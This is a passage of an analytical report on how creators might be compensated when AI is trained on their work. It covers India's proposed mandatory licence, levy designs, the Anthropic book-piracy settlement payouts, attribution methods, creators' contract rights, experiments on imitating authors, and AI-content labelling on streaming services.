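India's government has proposed going much further, in a working paper of 8 December 2025 that would let developers train on all lawfully accessed works without needing permission, in exchange for royalties set under the law, according to Live Law's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*. The European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025) reports that the committee behind the paper rejected both the free exception that technology companies wanted and the voluntary licensing that creators preferred.

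A single body, CRCAT, would administer the payments. Royalties would depend on revenue and cover past training, according to BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India*. Developers would owe nothing until they launched a product commercially (Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model*), so a start-up could experiment without paying. Creators could neither opt in nor opt out. The Indian digital rights group SFLC.in objects to this loss of control in its *Comments on DPIIT Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)*.

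The plan has stalled. The committee promised a second paper by February 2026, but by October it had not published it and had gone quiet, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). In the news agency ANI's case against OpenAI, the Delhi High Court held that developing language models would become unviable if training required licences from multiple sources, according to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. This is a better argument against separate deals with thousands of publishers than against one national licence.

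OpenAI has challenged part of the same ruling, arguing that Indian copyright law can't cover training on servers abroad (Business Standard, *OpenAI challenges Indian copyright law's reach over AI training done abroad*, 2026). If OpenAI wins, royalties that depend on an infringement in India might not cover most of the leading models. A charge on what AI companies earn from Indian customers would avoid this problem because it would apply wherever the training took place.

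### A levy with a limited right to object

*Consent and Compensation* (Pasquale and Sun, 2024) proposes a levy on AI providers, perhaps starting with the largest. A central authority would collect the levy and distribute the money to copyright owners whose work the providers had used without a licence. This remains an academic proposal. The authority would need to know whose work each company had used, which developers rarely disclose in full.

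The proposal includes a narrow opt-out. The owner would first have to show that the AI system had produced a copy of her work or something substantially similar. The company would then have to act, for example by removing the work from its datasets, filtering its outputs or trying to make the model "unlearn" the work. An illustrator whose drawings were used to train a generator that never reproduced them could receive money from the levy but couldn't opt out.

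Pasquale and Sun worry that too many objections would damage the training data. If a newspaper with high editorial standards withdrew, less reliable sources might fill the gap. They therefore want owners to be paid, partly to encourage them to leave their work in.

The United States has had a levy on digital audio recorders since 1992. Companies that make or import them pay 2 per cent of the price into a fund for songwriters, performers and record companies, and the law sets each group's share. The levy didn't cover computers, and a court decided in 1999 that it didn't cover a portable MP3 player either. People stopped buying the devices it did cover, and the money dwindled. A levy on chatbot subscriptions could fail the same way if companies built the models into search engines or paid for them with advertising.

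### The Anthropic settlement

The best-known payment to authors over AI came from a lawsuit. In August 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The payment covers books the company had downloaded from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi. Under US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), a book qualified only if it was on an agreed list and met these conditions:

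- Anthropic had downloaded it from one of the two libraries.
- It had an ISBN or ASIN, the identifying numbers used by booksellers and Amazon.
- Its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication.
- The registration came before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication.

The list contained 482,460 books, and by April 2026 owners had claimed 440,490 of them, or 91.3 per cent. The lawsuit accused Anthropic of downloading more than seven million books (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*). Many of those files were duplicates, but some books were left off the list because nobody had registered them in time. Foreign authors could qualify if they had an American registration (Wolters Kluwer, *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*), but a novelist published only in Portugal would have had little reason to get one.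 The publisher Macmillan has offered to compensate authors who lost out because it failed to register their books.

The court cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.6 million, well below the $187.5 million they had requested, as Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports. Two appeals filed in August challenge only the fees, according to Mealey's' *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (2026). The administrator expects to spend about $15 million. Leaving aside interest and smaller costs, each claimed book should therefore receive:

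(1,500,000,000 − 101,560,000 − 15,000,000) / 440,490 ≈ $3,141

For most trade and university press books, the default in the Anthropic copyright settlement is an equal split between author and publisher, so two co-authors would get a quarter each. Self-published authors and those who have regained their rights keep the full payment, while textbook authors' shares depend on their contracts. A court-appointed official decides disputes that authors and publishers can't resolve. Some publishers mistakenly claimed the whole amount, according to the Authors Guild's *Important Information Regarding Anthropic Copyright Settlement Claim Notices* (2026).

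The first payments went out in the week of 23 November 2026. They were $2,203.56 a book, about 70 per cent of the total, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. An author with the default half share therefore got $1,101.78. Payments on disputed claims have to wait. The remaining 30 per cent or so depends on Anthropic's final deposit of $450 million plus interest, due within 30 days of its stock market listing. Faisal puts that deadline at around 19 December.

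#### Why $3,000 is not the price of training

The authors' class action against Anthropic covered only piracy, so Faisal misreads the settlement in describing about $3,000 a book as the first court-recognised value for AI training data. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use. Anthropic has stated that it didn't use any part of the two pirate collections to train its commercially released models.

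The settlement amount reflects the penalties for copyright infringement. American courts can ordinarily award $750 to $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate. The settlement pays about four times the minimum. The HarperCollins deal is better evidence of what a company will pay for lawful training, though it involved selected books from one publisher.

Authors gave up their claims over Anthropic's copying up to 25 August 2025, but can still sue over the outputs of its models or over its later conduct. Charles Graeber, one of the three authors who brought the case, was proud of the result but hesitated to call it an all-out win, according to NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026).

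### How much would each creator get?

The settlement paid thousands of dollars because relatively few books shared a large sum. A levy would have to cover many more people. The basic calculation is:

payment per creator = rate × revenue / number of claimants

As an illustration, a 1 per cent levy on $100 billion of revenue, shared by 10 million people, gives:

0.01 × 100,000,000,000 / 10,000,000 = $100 each

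Actual revenue figures from early 2026 give a smaller payment. OpenAI then had annualised revenue (recent income scaled up to a full year) of more than $20 billion, and Anthropic had about $14 billion. On a combined $34 billion, the same levy pays $34 each. Both companies have probably grown considerably since, and the total leaves out Google and many others, so the table also includes a much larger hypothetical figure.

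For comparison, authors' median income is "barely $20,000 a year", according to a statement about the settlement that the blogger Taylor quotes. This figure is only a rough guide to what illustrators or musicians earn.

| Revenue | Rate | Claimants | Payment each | Share of a $20,000 income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion (illustrative) | 1% | 10 million | $100 | 0.5% |
| $34 billion (early 2026) | 1% | 10 million | $34 | 0.17% |
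| $34 billion (early 2026) | 1% | 1 million | $340 | 1.7% |
| $34 billion (early 2026) | 30% | 10 million | $1,020 | 5.1% |
| $300 billion (illustrative) | 1% | 10 million | $300 | 1.5% |

Even the $34 is an overestimate, because it leaves out the cost of finding claimants, checking their claims and sending the money. Administering the Anthropic settlement costs about $15 million for 440,490 claimed books, coincidentally also about $34 a book. A permanent scheme would cost less per person once it had everyone's details, but a 1 per cent levy could still spend much of its income on administration.

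Payments of this size would not make up for displacement either. The early Upwork study found that freelance writers' monthly earnings fell by 5 per cent, which would be $1,000 a year for someone earning $20,000. Paying $1,000 each to 10 million people would cost $10 billion, or 29 per cent of the early 2026 revenue. If developers passed the whole cost on to customers, a $20 subscription would rise by nearly $6, compared with 20 cents for a 1 per cent levy.

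The number of claimants matters as much as the rate. Ten million is a guess, and the real number could be much higher if anyone who had ever posted a drawing or blog article could apply. A fund could pay only people who earn most of their living from creative work, but many others whose work helped train the models would then get nothing.

### Dividing the money

Paying every creator an equal share is the simplest method, because nobody has to work out which works each model was trained on. But a novelist with twenty books would get the same as someone who has published one short story. Paying per work would reward people for splitting their work into smaller pieces or registering thousands of AI-generated pictures as their own.

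A fund could also pay according to how much people use a work. Adobe has paid bonuses to contributors whose stock images helped train its image generator, based on how many images they had supplied and how often customers had licensed them. Such records already exist and are fairly hard to fake, but a picture that sells well doesn't necessarily improve a model much. Use is easier to count when an AI search tool looks up an article to answer a question, because the company can log each lookup.

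The most ambitious approach pays for each work's measured influence on what a model can do. Suppose a developer has three portfolios. Ana and Bea draw nearly identical city streets, and Carla draws plants. Either street portfolio alone makes the model worth $60, and Carla's alone makes it worth $40. Carla's and one street portfolio together make it worth $100, and adding the other street portfolio doesn't increase that.

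One way to measure influence is to remove each portfolio and see how much value the model loses. Removing Carla's lowers the model's value by $40. Removing only Ana's or only Bea's doesn't lower it at all, because the model can learn the same things from the other. The two street artists would get nothing, even though their overlapping portfolios together contributed $60.

The Shapley value fixes this by averaging what each portfolio adds over every order in which the portfolios could arrive. Ana's adds $60 when it arrives before Bea's and nothing when it arrives after, so she gets an average of $30. Bea also gets $30 and Carla gets $40, which adds up to the full $100. Artists with many imitators still get paid something, and Carla gets full credit for the drawings nobody else could supply.

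An exact calculation requires the value of every possible combination of works, and the developer would have to train and test a model to find each value. Three portfolios have eight combinations, including the one with no works, and twenty have more than a million. The Lisbon illustrator's 300 drawings alone have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

Researchers therefore use shortcuts, such as testing a random sample of combinations, training smaller models, or estimating mathematically how an output would change if one example counted for slightly less. All of these become unreliable for a single drawing among billions. Training the same model twice on the same data in a different random order gives slightly different results, and that difference can easily be larger than the effect of one drawing. Even with a perfect method, someone would have to decide what to measure. A drawing might improve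 a model's pictures of trams without improving the advertisements that bring in most of its revenue.

A more practical scheme might measure influence only for large groups of works. With ten groups, such as news, fiction, songs and illustration, there are 1,024 combinations, which researchers could test on small models. Each group could then divide its share using sales or other records. This would be unfair to some individuals, but a fund that tried to measure the influence of every work might spend more on computing than it paid out.

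### Would payment lead to more creative work?

The economic case for payment is that creators who earn nothing will produce less, and AI will eventually get worse too. Pasquale and Sun compare AI to a parasite that can overwhelm its host. With less new human work, developers would train on more AI-generated material, which can make later models worse. Farboodi and colleagues predict a similar decline and see an early warning in Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that lost much of its traffic after ChatGPT was released.

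Stack Overflow is an awkward example because it never paid its users for their answers. They may have stopped writing because fewer people were asking, and a training fee wouldn't bring the questions back. The stock-image marketplace is closer to the problem the theory describes, because it did pay artists. The number working without AI fell by 29 per cent after AI images arrived. But those artists were losing sales to AI images, and a training fee of $34 a year would have persuaded few of them to stay.

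The effect on new work also depends on how a fund divides its money. An illustrator who gets the same payment whether or not she draws has no extra reason to draw. A payment based on recent licensed sales would reward new work, though most of it would go to people who were still selling. Developers could also encourage new work by commissioning particular material they lacked, such as drawings of surgical instruments, but that wouldn't compensate illustrators for past use of their work in training.

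Opponents argue that payment would make AI more expensive and protect the companies that can afford it. This is a serious objection to direct licences. At HarperCollins's price of $5,000 a title, licensing 200,000 books for three years would cost $1 billion. Microsoft could pay that, but few start-ups could, and start-ups would need the money before they had any customers.

A charge on revenue is much easier for a start-up to bear, because the company owes nothing until it has revenue. India's proposal to collect royalties only after commercial launch would also help start-ups, as would a levy that began with the largest providers. A revenue charge works less well for models that developers give away. If a company publishes an image generator for anyone to download, it may earn no revenue from it, while thousands of advertising agencies use the generator on their own computers instead of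 hiring illustrators. The authority would have to charge those agencies, or accept that the fund will receive nothing for some of the AI that competes with illustrators.

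## Who receives the money, and whether licensed AI replaces fewer people

A licence fee for AI training goes first to the copyright owner, which for much creative work is a company. The creator then gets whatever her contract provides, which may be nothing. Even a creator who receives a generous share of the fee can lose commissions to the model her work helped train.

### Where a licence fee goes

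Book authors have the clearest terms so far. Under the HarperCollins deal described earlier, an author who agrees gets half the fee. According to Publishers Weekly (2024), that half doesn't count against her advance, the money a publisher pays up front and then recovers from royalties, so an author whose book never earned back its advance would still get $2,500. Authors usually keep their copyright and older contracts rarely mentioned AI, so the publisher had good reason to ask first. Publishers that write AI training into new contracts may not need to ask for permission.

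In other fields, creators often have weaker terms.

| Who made the work | Who sells the licence | What the maker gets |
|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins non-fiction author | The publisher, if she agrees | $2,500 of the $5,000 |
| Hollywood screenwriter | The studio | No guaranteed payment, though her union may ask to discuss one |
| Staff reporter or designer | The employer | Her wages, unless her contract provides more |
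| Photographer with a picture agency | The agency, if its contract allows | Whatever share the contract sets |
| Illustrator who kept her copyright | The illustrator | The whole fee, if a developer makes an offer |

Even a large fee can come to very little for each photographer. Suppose a picture agency licenses 10 million photographs for $20 million and passes on 33 per cent, the share that the stock-image marketplace described earlier pays on ordinary sales:

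20,000,000 × 0.33 / 10,000,000 = $0.66 a photograph

A photographer with 2,000 pictures in the collection gets $1,320, and the agency keeps $13.4 million.

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner, says music has been through a similar dispute. Early hip-hop artists sampled records without permission. Many of the musicians they sampled were poor because of bad record contracts, and were understandably angry. Courts and record labels then made licences the norm. Doctorow says a sample now typically costs a new musician $500 out of her advance, and the money usually goes to a label instead of the musician who played the original notes.

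### Creators against the companies they work for

*IP can't save you from AI*, an August 2026 post on Doctorow's blog Pluralistic, argues that copyright gives creators something to sell but not the power to get a good price. More people want to be professional artists than the industry needs, and mergers have left them with few buyers. Doctorow counts five publishers, four studios and three record labels. Congress has repeatedly strengthened copyright since 1976, yet he says creators now get a smaller share of media companies' profits than ever. He thinks a right over AI training would follow the same pattern. He gives no figures for creators' share, and other changes, such as streaming, could explain part of any decline.

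Doctorow expects that if creators gained a new right over training, media companies would demand it in every standard contract. He wrote in 2024 that big games studios already required voice actors to begin each recording session by granting permission to train AI on their voices, or else give up the job.

Doctorow also doubts that media companies want to stop AI from replacing people. *Supreme Court saves artists from AI*, published on Pluralistic in March 2026, reports that when Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney, the record labels' trade association responded by calling for "partnerships" with AI companies. Doctorow takes this to mean that the owners of big catalogues would use a right to control AI training to collect fees, then use the resulting models to make works without paying creators.

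Brookings' *Copyright alone cannot protect the future of creative work* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Earlier technologies copied existing works, so copyright law could settle who got paid. Generative AI produces new works, and the essay predicts that studios and publishers will use it themselves to cut costs. The deeper conflict is therefore between these companies and "their own workers and suppliers". The essay recommends the screenwriters' 2023 contract as a model but notes that only 9.9 per cent of American workers belong to a union. It discloses that Meta and Amazon donate to Brookings and says the donations did not influence it.

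This argument fits Hollywood well, because the studios that screenwriters went on strike against wanted to use AI and also own the scripts. It fits a freelance illustrator who draws restaurant menus much less well. She would receive any licence fee directly rather than through a publisher, and the restaurant that stops hiring her never owned a catalogue to license, so her dispute over training is with the AI company.

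Doctorow also goes too far when he predicts that AI companies "won't be paying us for those licenses". HarperCollins gave authors half the money, as did the default terms of the Anthropic settlement. But those authors had kept their copyrights, and a staff designer has nothing comparable to bargain with.

### Rights that creators can't sign away

If creators lose their rights by signing contracts, a law could make some rights impossible to sign away. The EU's 2019 copyright directive already does this with its "best-seller" rule, which lets an author or performer claim more money if the agreed payment is disproportionately low compared with what the company later earns from the work. The company must also tell her regularly how it is using the work and how much revenue the work brings in. Rättzén (2025), in *Bridging the Workers’ Data Value Gap in the Age of Corporate Automation*, explains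 that a contract can't exclude these rules, even by choosing the law of a country outside the EU.

The cameraman of *Das Boot* won the best-known case under an older German version of this rule, which brought him €462,000 on top of his original lump sum of €104,303. In 2011, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a payment was far too low if it was less than half of what would be fair.

Suppose a publisher pays an illustrator €10,000 for 500 pictures and later licenses them for AI training. If a court decides that €25,000 would have been fair given the extra revenue, her €10,000 is less than half, so under the 2011 test she could claim the other €15,000. If the fair amount is €18,000, she gets nothing more. A licence that earned the publisher €1 a picture would bring in €500, far too little to reopen her contract. German law has since adopted the directive's wording, so courts may now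 draw the line elsewhere.

Creators rarely use such rules. Rättzén cites Dutch research that found they feared being blacklisted, and going to court is expensive. A study for the European Parliament found that best-seller clauses often help only people who already have enough market power to renegotiate. The directive lets organisations representing creators start a dispute procedure for them, which might reduce the fear of retaliation, but the procedure is voluntary.

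Another rule in German law could give some creators a veto. If a company wants to use a work in a way nobody knew about when the author signed the contract, it must notify her, and she can refuse. An illustrator who signed in 2012 could argue that AI training is such a use. But courts have applied the rule narrowly, to innovations that consumers experience as new and that could open new markets.

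A guaranteed share is easier to collect because nobody has to sue. American law already provides one for recordings played on internet radio. Half of the royalty goes to the owner of the recording, 45 per cent to the featured performers and 5 per cent to session musicians and singers. If the same split applied to a $10 million fee for training AI on recordings, performers would share $5 million even if they had signed away their copyrights. Doctorow supports collective licences that creators can't bargain away, despite his doubts about copyright.

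American law also lets many creators take back rights they have sold, whatever the contract says, but generally only after 35 years. An illustrator who signs over her drawings in 2026 would have to wait until about 2061, when the models trained on them will presumably be long obsolete.

Doctorow's preferred protection is the rule that an AI system can't be an author, which nobody owns and so nobody can sell. In March 2026, the US Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal against a ruling that applied it. A studio that wants to own a whole film therefore still has to pay people to make it. The Brookings essay acknowledges that this might force companies to keep their creative staff, but argues that the effect is accidental and will not last, and that copyright should cover AI-generated works if a person's prompts are creative enough. The rule also protects jobs only where clients care about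 ownership, and a restaurant, for example, doesn't lose much if somebody copies the picture on its menu.

### Employers that train AI on their own staff's work

Acemoglu and colleagues call training on employees' work "an appealing shortcut with dangerous implications for workers". They point out that few people would willingly train an apprentice who was meant to replace them. Rättzén describes a graphic designer who lost his job in 2024. The designer said his employer had first fed six years of his designs into an AI system. The system needed 30 seconds to produce a design that used to take him 30 minutes.

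A right to license training doesn't help this designer if his employer owns the designs. Rättzén looks for other legal remedies and finds that most of them fail:

- Courts in Britain and the United States can set aside grossly unfair contracts, but giving copyright to an employer is so common that they would be unlikely to find it unfair.
- A claim that the employer has unjustly enriched itself runs into the fact that it paid the agreed wages.
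- British redundancy law asks whether the employer needs fewer people for the work, and the answer doesn't depend on whose designs trained the software.
- Data protection law covers information about identifiable people, so an employer may be able to remove names and keep the designs.

An employer can also sell the material. Doctorow wrote in August 2026, citing the news site Axios, that the trustees of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines had sold its employees' emails, memos and calendar entries to Google for AI training. Spirit owned what its employees had written at work, so the trustees could sell it like any other asset. An animation studio could likewise sell its sketches and production notes to an AI developer.

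Rättzén thinks the European best-seller rule is the most promising remedy. Sweden wanted to exclude employment contracts from the directive, but other countries objected that this would make the rule easy to avoid. The final text does not exclude them, so a staff designer could argue that her salary was disproportionately low once her employer had used her work as data.

She would still face several obstacles. In Spain, the Netherlands, Poland and Hungary, the law itself gives employers the copyright, so a court might decide that she transferred no rights and there is nothing to adjust. The directive also suggests that an employer that only uses a work internally, without exploiting it, may owe nothing extra. And the rule compares her pay with the revenue from her work, but a private design tool mainly saves wages.

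Even if she overcame these obstacles, a court would have to put a price on her contribution. In one of Rättzén's examples, ten documents are worth €100, but fifty similar documents are worth €1,000 as training data. At €10 each, the fifty would be worth €500, so pooling them adds another €500. If five employees wrote ten documents each, they could reasonably split the extra €500 equally. In a real company with thousands of staff and years of files, it would be much harder to work out who had added what.

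The rule might also discourage some automation. Rättzén worries that large claims could slow companies down, which would be an advantage for staff. But the rule gives staff no right to keep their jobs, and a redundant designer might have to sue a former employer for money while looking for work.

### The "licensing mirage"

Even if the law solved all of these problems and every creator got a fair share, a marketing manager who needs a picture would still compare an illustrator's $400 with a few cents for the generator. Slater (2025), a consultant who helped build Google's public policy team, argues in *AI Training, the Licensing Mirage, and Effective Alternatives to Support Creative Workers* that licensing is therefore irrelevant to whether companies replace people. He points out that supporters of licensing usually assume developers can build powerful models from licensed data. If that is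 true, a company that wants to save money will use such a model as readily as an unlicensed one. A record label might not even need to buy a licence, because it already controls a large catalogue to train on.

Slater also doesn't expect the payments to make up for lost work. The image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on more than 2 billion images, and Stability AI, the company that commercialised it, was once worth about $1 billion. Dividing the company's entire value among the images would give about 50 cents each, or $150 for an illustrator with 300 drawings. Dividing the entire value of a $100 billion company the same way would give her $15,000.

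Slater offers no evidence for his assumption that licensed models can be good enough to compete with people, but the available evidence mostly supports it. EleutherAI's text model, described earlier, is one example. In 2023, researchers trained an image generator called CommonCanvas on about 70 million pictures that photographers had released under Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse them. Human judges rated its best version about as highly as Stable Diffusion 2. But the researchers generated the captions with another AI model, which had been trained on scraped pictures. These results don't show that licensed data would be enough to match the best models of 2026.

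A licensed model can still replace commissioned work even if other models are better. Adobe trained its generator mainly on stock images it had the right to use, and promotes it as safe for commercial work. An advertising agency whose lawyers had banned generators trained on scraped pictures might allow this one. Licensing could speed up displacement, because it removes a reason for cautious clients to keep hiring people.

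Readers often can't tell that a book contains AI-generated text, let alone whether the AI's developer licensed its training data. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran detection software on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon. The software attributed more than a quarter of the text to AI in some of the novels, none of which disclosed AI use. These novels made up about 20 per cent of the sample's sales by the second quarter of 2026, up from almost none in early 2023.

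Novels with no detected AI text also earned less over time. Revenue from pre-orders and the first 90 days on sale gives the fairest comparison, because it treats old and new books alike. By that measure, novels released in 2025 earned less on average than those released in 2023 in seven of eight genres. The exception was fantasy and horror, where AI arrived latest and spread least, and revenue per novel rose by 35 per cent. This pattern fits the theory that AI novels replace human ones. But the study is observational, and revenue per novel had risen in 2024, when AI was already spreading, so other changes in the market must have mattered too.

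Slater may underestimate how valuable permission is to novelists. Among the top-selling novels, those with substantial AI text contained more rare phrases from existing books than the human-written ones did, and the AI novels with more of these phrases earned more. A model that had never learned from those books might therefore write novels that sold less well, although the finding is only a correlation.

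### What permission could still change

Slater's argument depends on developers getting the licences they need, but creators might refuse. The ability to refuse gives creators control over their work, which is a different benefit from a fee and one that Acemoglu and colleagues also value. Pasquale and colleagues warn that artists with a distinctive style may be almost unable to sell new work once AI can produce cheap substitutes. The right to refuse a licence could be worth far more to these artists than a fee of 50 cents a picture.

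Paying for permission also makes it more expensive to replace people with AI, though probably only slightly for a general image generator. If licences cost a developer $1 billion and its customers generate 10 billion pictures while the licences last, each picture costs 10 cents more. Few clients would go back to an illustrator over 10 cents a picture, just as few would over a tax on computing power.

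Conditions on how AI companies use licensed work could do more to prevent displacement. An illustrator might license her drawings for a tool that identifies plants but not for one that makes book covers, or forbid an image generator from imitating her style when users enter her name. The HarperCollins deal includes what the publisher calls "clear guardrails around model output", according to Fortune (2024). Such limits can leave gaps. In 2025, OpenAI's image generator blocked requests to imitate living artists but still allowed "broader studio styles", and users produced a large number of pictures that looked like Studio Ghibli's films.

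Whoever owns the right to license a work also decides what the license conditions protect. Doctorow expects studios to demand that AI companies prevent outputs that compete with the studios' own films. A studio would have no reason to forbid a private model that lets it hire fewer storyboard artists. Conditions that protect creative workers are therefore more likely where the workers still own the rights or can negotiate through a union.

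### An experiment with prize-winning authors' books

The right to refuse should matter most to an author whose readers value her particular voice. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested how well AI could imitate such authors. They paid 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes $75 per passage to write up to 450 words, each passage in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. Three AI models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, got the same instructions and 20 sample passages from each author's work that the writers did.

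For 30 living authors, the team also bought all their books as e-books and, without asking permission, fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's work. The 28 writers and 516 other readers with college degrees then compared pairs of passages, one by a person and one by AI, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work.

The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage. The percentages for instructions alone are calculated from the study's odds ratios, and the others are its own estimates.

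| Readers and question | AI with instructions and samples | AI fine-tuned on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers: which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| General readers: which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
| General readers: which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

After fine-tuning, trained writers switched to preferring the model's writing, and general readers preferred it more strongly than before. For 28 of the 30 authors imitated, readers preferred the fine-tuned model's writing more often than not. Authors who had published less weren't noticeably harder to imitate.

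Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, whereas the writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 doesn't include the cost of turning the raw text into a coherent novel, which could easily be thousands of dollars.

The AI beat other people's imitations of Atwood and Han, not Atwood and Han themselves, in passages about a page long. General readers agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance, so their average preference hides very different tastes. People may have an advantage over AI in longer texts. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026), participants who were paid for about four hours' work on each book often preferred the human translation. But the models in the 2025 experiment are now more than two years old, and newer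 ones would probably do better.

### How much one creator's refusal changes

If the law let an author refuse fine-tuning, she could stop a publisher from legally making the most convincing imitation of her. As a rough estimate from the experiment, general readers would then find the AI passage closer to her style 51 per cent of the time instead of 80 per cent. That difference would benefit a novelist with a recognisable voice, and it is the best evidence that permission can limit displacement.

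It wouldn't protect her from AI novels in general. General readers preferred the AI's writing 57 per cent of the time even when the models had no author-specific training. Those models had probably already learned from many of these authors' books, so the figure might be lower if every author could refuse. But if only she refused, a developer could still train on thousands of other novels and publish books that competed with hers.

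She could also sell permission at a high price. Suppose she has written five books and asks $20,000 for the right to fine-tune on each, or $100,000 in total. A publisher that wanted one imitation would save money by paying a human writer $25,000 instead. But if it wanted 20, the licence would come to only $5,000 a novel, leaving plenty of money for editing. Her price would therefore deter small imitators but not a company that planned to produce imitations in bulk. To prevent that, she would have to limit the number of imitations or refuse permission.

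An illustrator whose clients want a pleasant picture of a tram has much less power. Her 300 drawings would make up 0.000015 per cent of a training set of 2 billion images, so nobody would notice if they were missing. Refusing may still matter to her because she can keep her work out of a product she objects to, but it won't bring back a client who never asked for her style.

Refusals would affect that client only if enough illustrators acted together to make the generator noticeably worse or more expensive. In the United States, freelancers who organised such a refusal could face an antitrust claim. A developer could also still use old pictures, work from willing artists and the catalogues of agencies that want the licensing income.

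## Labels, likeness rights and income support

Governments and companies can also act after training, when somebody sells AI output or a creator has already lost income. They can label AI-made works, deny those works copyright, give performers rights over their voices, or pay artists directly. These measures don't require anyone to identify which works a developer trained on, so they can operate even where the law allows training without payment.

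### How buyers find out that AI made something

The simplest way to identify AI-made work is to ask whoever supplies it. Spotify relies on record companies to declare AI music voluntarily, according to *BBC asks why Spotify still has no AI music filter* (Wieduwilt, 2026). But a company that expects listeners to avoid AI music has a reason not to declare it.

Generators can also mark their output. Some attach a statement to the file, but many websites remove it, as they remove an illustrator's opt-out. Others add a watermark, a faint pattern in the pixels or sound that people don't notice but software can read. Watermarks survive copying better, but people who run a freely downloadable generator on their own computers can often switch them off.

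Deezer, a streaming service based in Paris, uses software that searches recordings for traces left by popular music generators such as Suno and Udio. Deezer (2026) puts the software's accuracy at 99.8 per cent. If 90,000 human recordings arrive in a day and the software gets 0.2 per cent of them wrong, it will flag 180 as AI. Deezer licenses the software to other companies, so it benefits from reporting a high figure. Short texts, such as a forty-word product description, are harder to check than songs because they contain very few clues.

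The EU's AI Act requires developers to make their generators mark output in a form that software can read. Wieduwilt gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement, although the European Commission had proposed giving generators already on the market more time. People who publish deepfakes (AI images, sound or video that could pass for real people, places or events) must disclose that AI was involved. A similar duty applies to AI text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

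These rules target deception, so they don't require disclosure for much of the work that creators are losing. A client doesn't have to tell customers that AI made a cartoon tram on a brochure, because it isn't a deepfake, or a description of a kettle, because it doesn't inform the public about a matter of public interest. The generator must still put its hidden mark in both.

Since June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose synthetic performers. The fine is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones, which is small compared with the cost of hiring actors for a national campaign. South Korea has also announced plans to make advertisers label AI content.

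### Do labels change what people buy?

In October 2025, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults in eight countries in a study commissioned by Deezer (Deezer, 2025). Eighty per cent agreed that fully AI-generated music should be clearly labelled, and 45 per cent of those who use streaming services wanted to be able to filter it out. Listeners would need labels to tell the difference, because 97 per cent failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human one.

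People's behaviour is less encouraging for creators. The stock-image marketplace described earlier accepted AI pictures only if artists labelled them, yet sales of pictures made without AI fell by 28 per cent. A client who needs a picture of a tennis ball for a website has little reason to care who made it. The labels may have limited the fall in sales, but they didn't stop clients from switching to AI pictures.

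Labels may matter more for novels and songs. In several experiments, people rated the same artwork lower when they believed a machine had made it. Researchers detected substantial AI text in some self-published novels, none of which disclosed it, so readers couldn't choose whether to avoid it. Amazon already asks authors who self-publish with it whether they used AI, but it doesn't show customers the answer. Displaying it would cost Amazon little, though authors could still lie.

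Labelling rules also have to specify how much AI use requires a label. One songwriter might use AI to clean up a noisy recording, while another types a single sentence into a generator. Giving both the same label would harm the first for little reason. Deezer avoids part of this problem by labelling only fully AI-generated tracks, but this means a song with a human singer and an AI band can go unlabelled.

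### Deezer goes beyond labelling

Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in October 2026, according to the company announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). On peak days they made up more than half of all new music. By April, the number had already risen from about 10,000 a day to 75,000 in little over a year, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026). It reached 90,000 in June, so the growth may have slowed since then.

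These tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams on Deezer, and in 2025 up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent. In a typical fraud, somebody uploads thousands of songs and uses automated accounts to play them. Streaming services generally divide a pot of money according to each track's share of plays, so the fake plays reduce other musicians' income.

Deezer withholds royalties from streams it finds to be fraudulent. If the royalty pot were €1 million and AI tracks had 3 per cent of streams, they would collect about €30,000 without this rule. Withholding royalties from 85 per cent of those streams would cut that to roughly €4,500, and human musicians would share most of the difference. Deezer will also remove AI tracks that are used for fraud or that nobody has played for six months, according to its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026).

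Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its automatic recommendations and the playlists its staff compile. By August 2026, it had excluded more than 42 million tracks this way. A label works only if listeners notice it and choose something else, and many people play a playlist without looking at the screen. Excluding AI tracks gives those plays to human musicians without requiring listeners to do anything. A switch that also hides AI music from search results is due before the end of the year.

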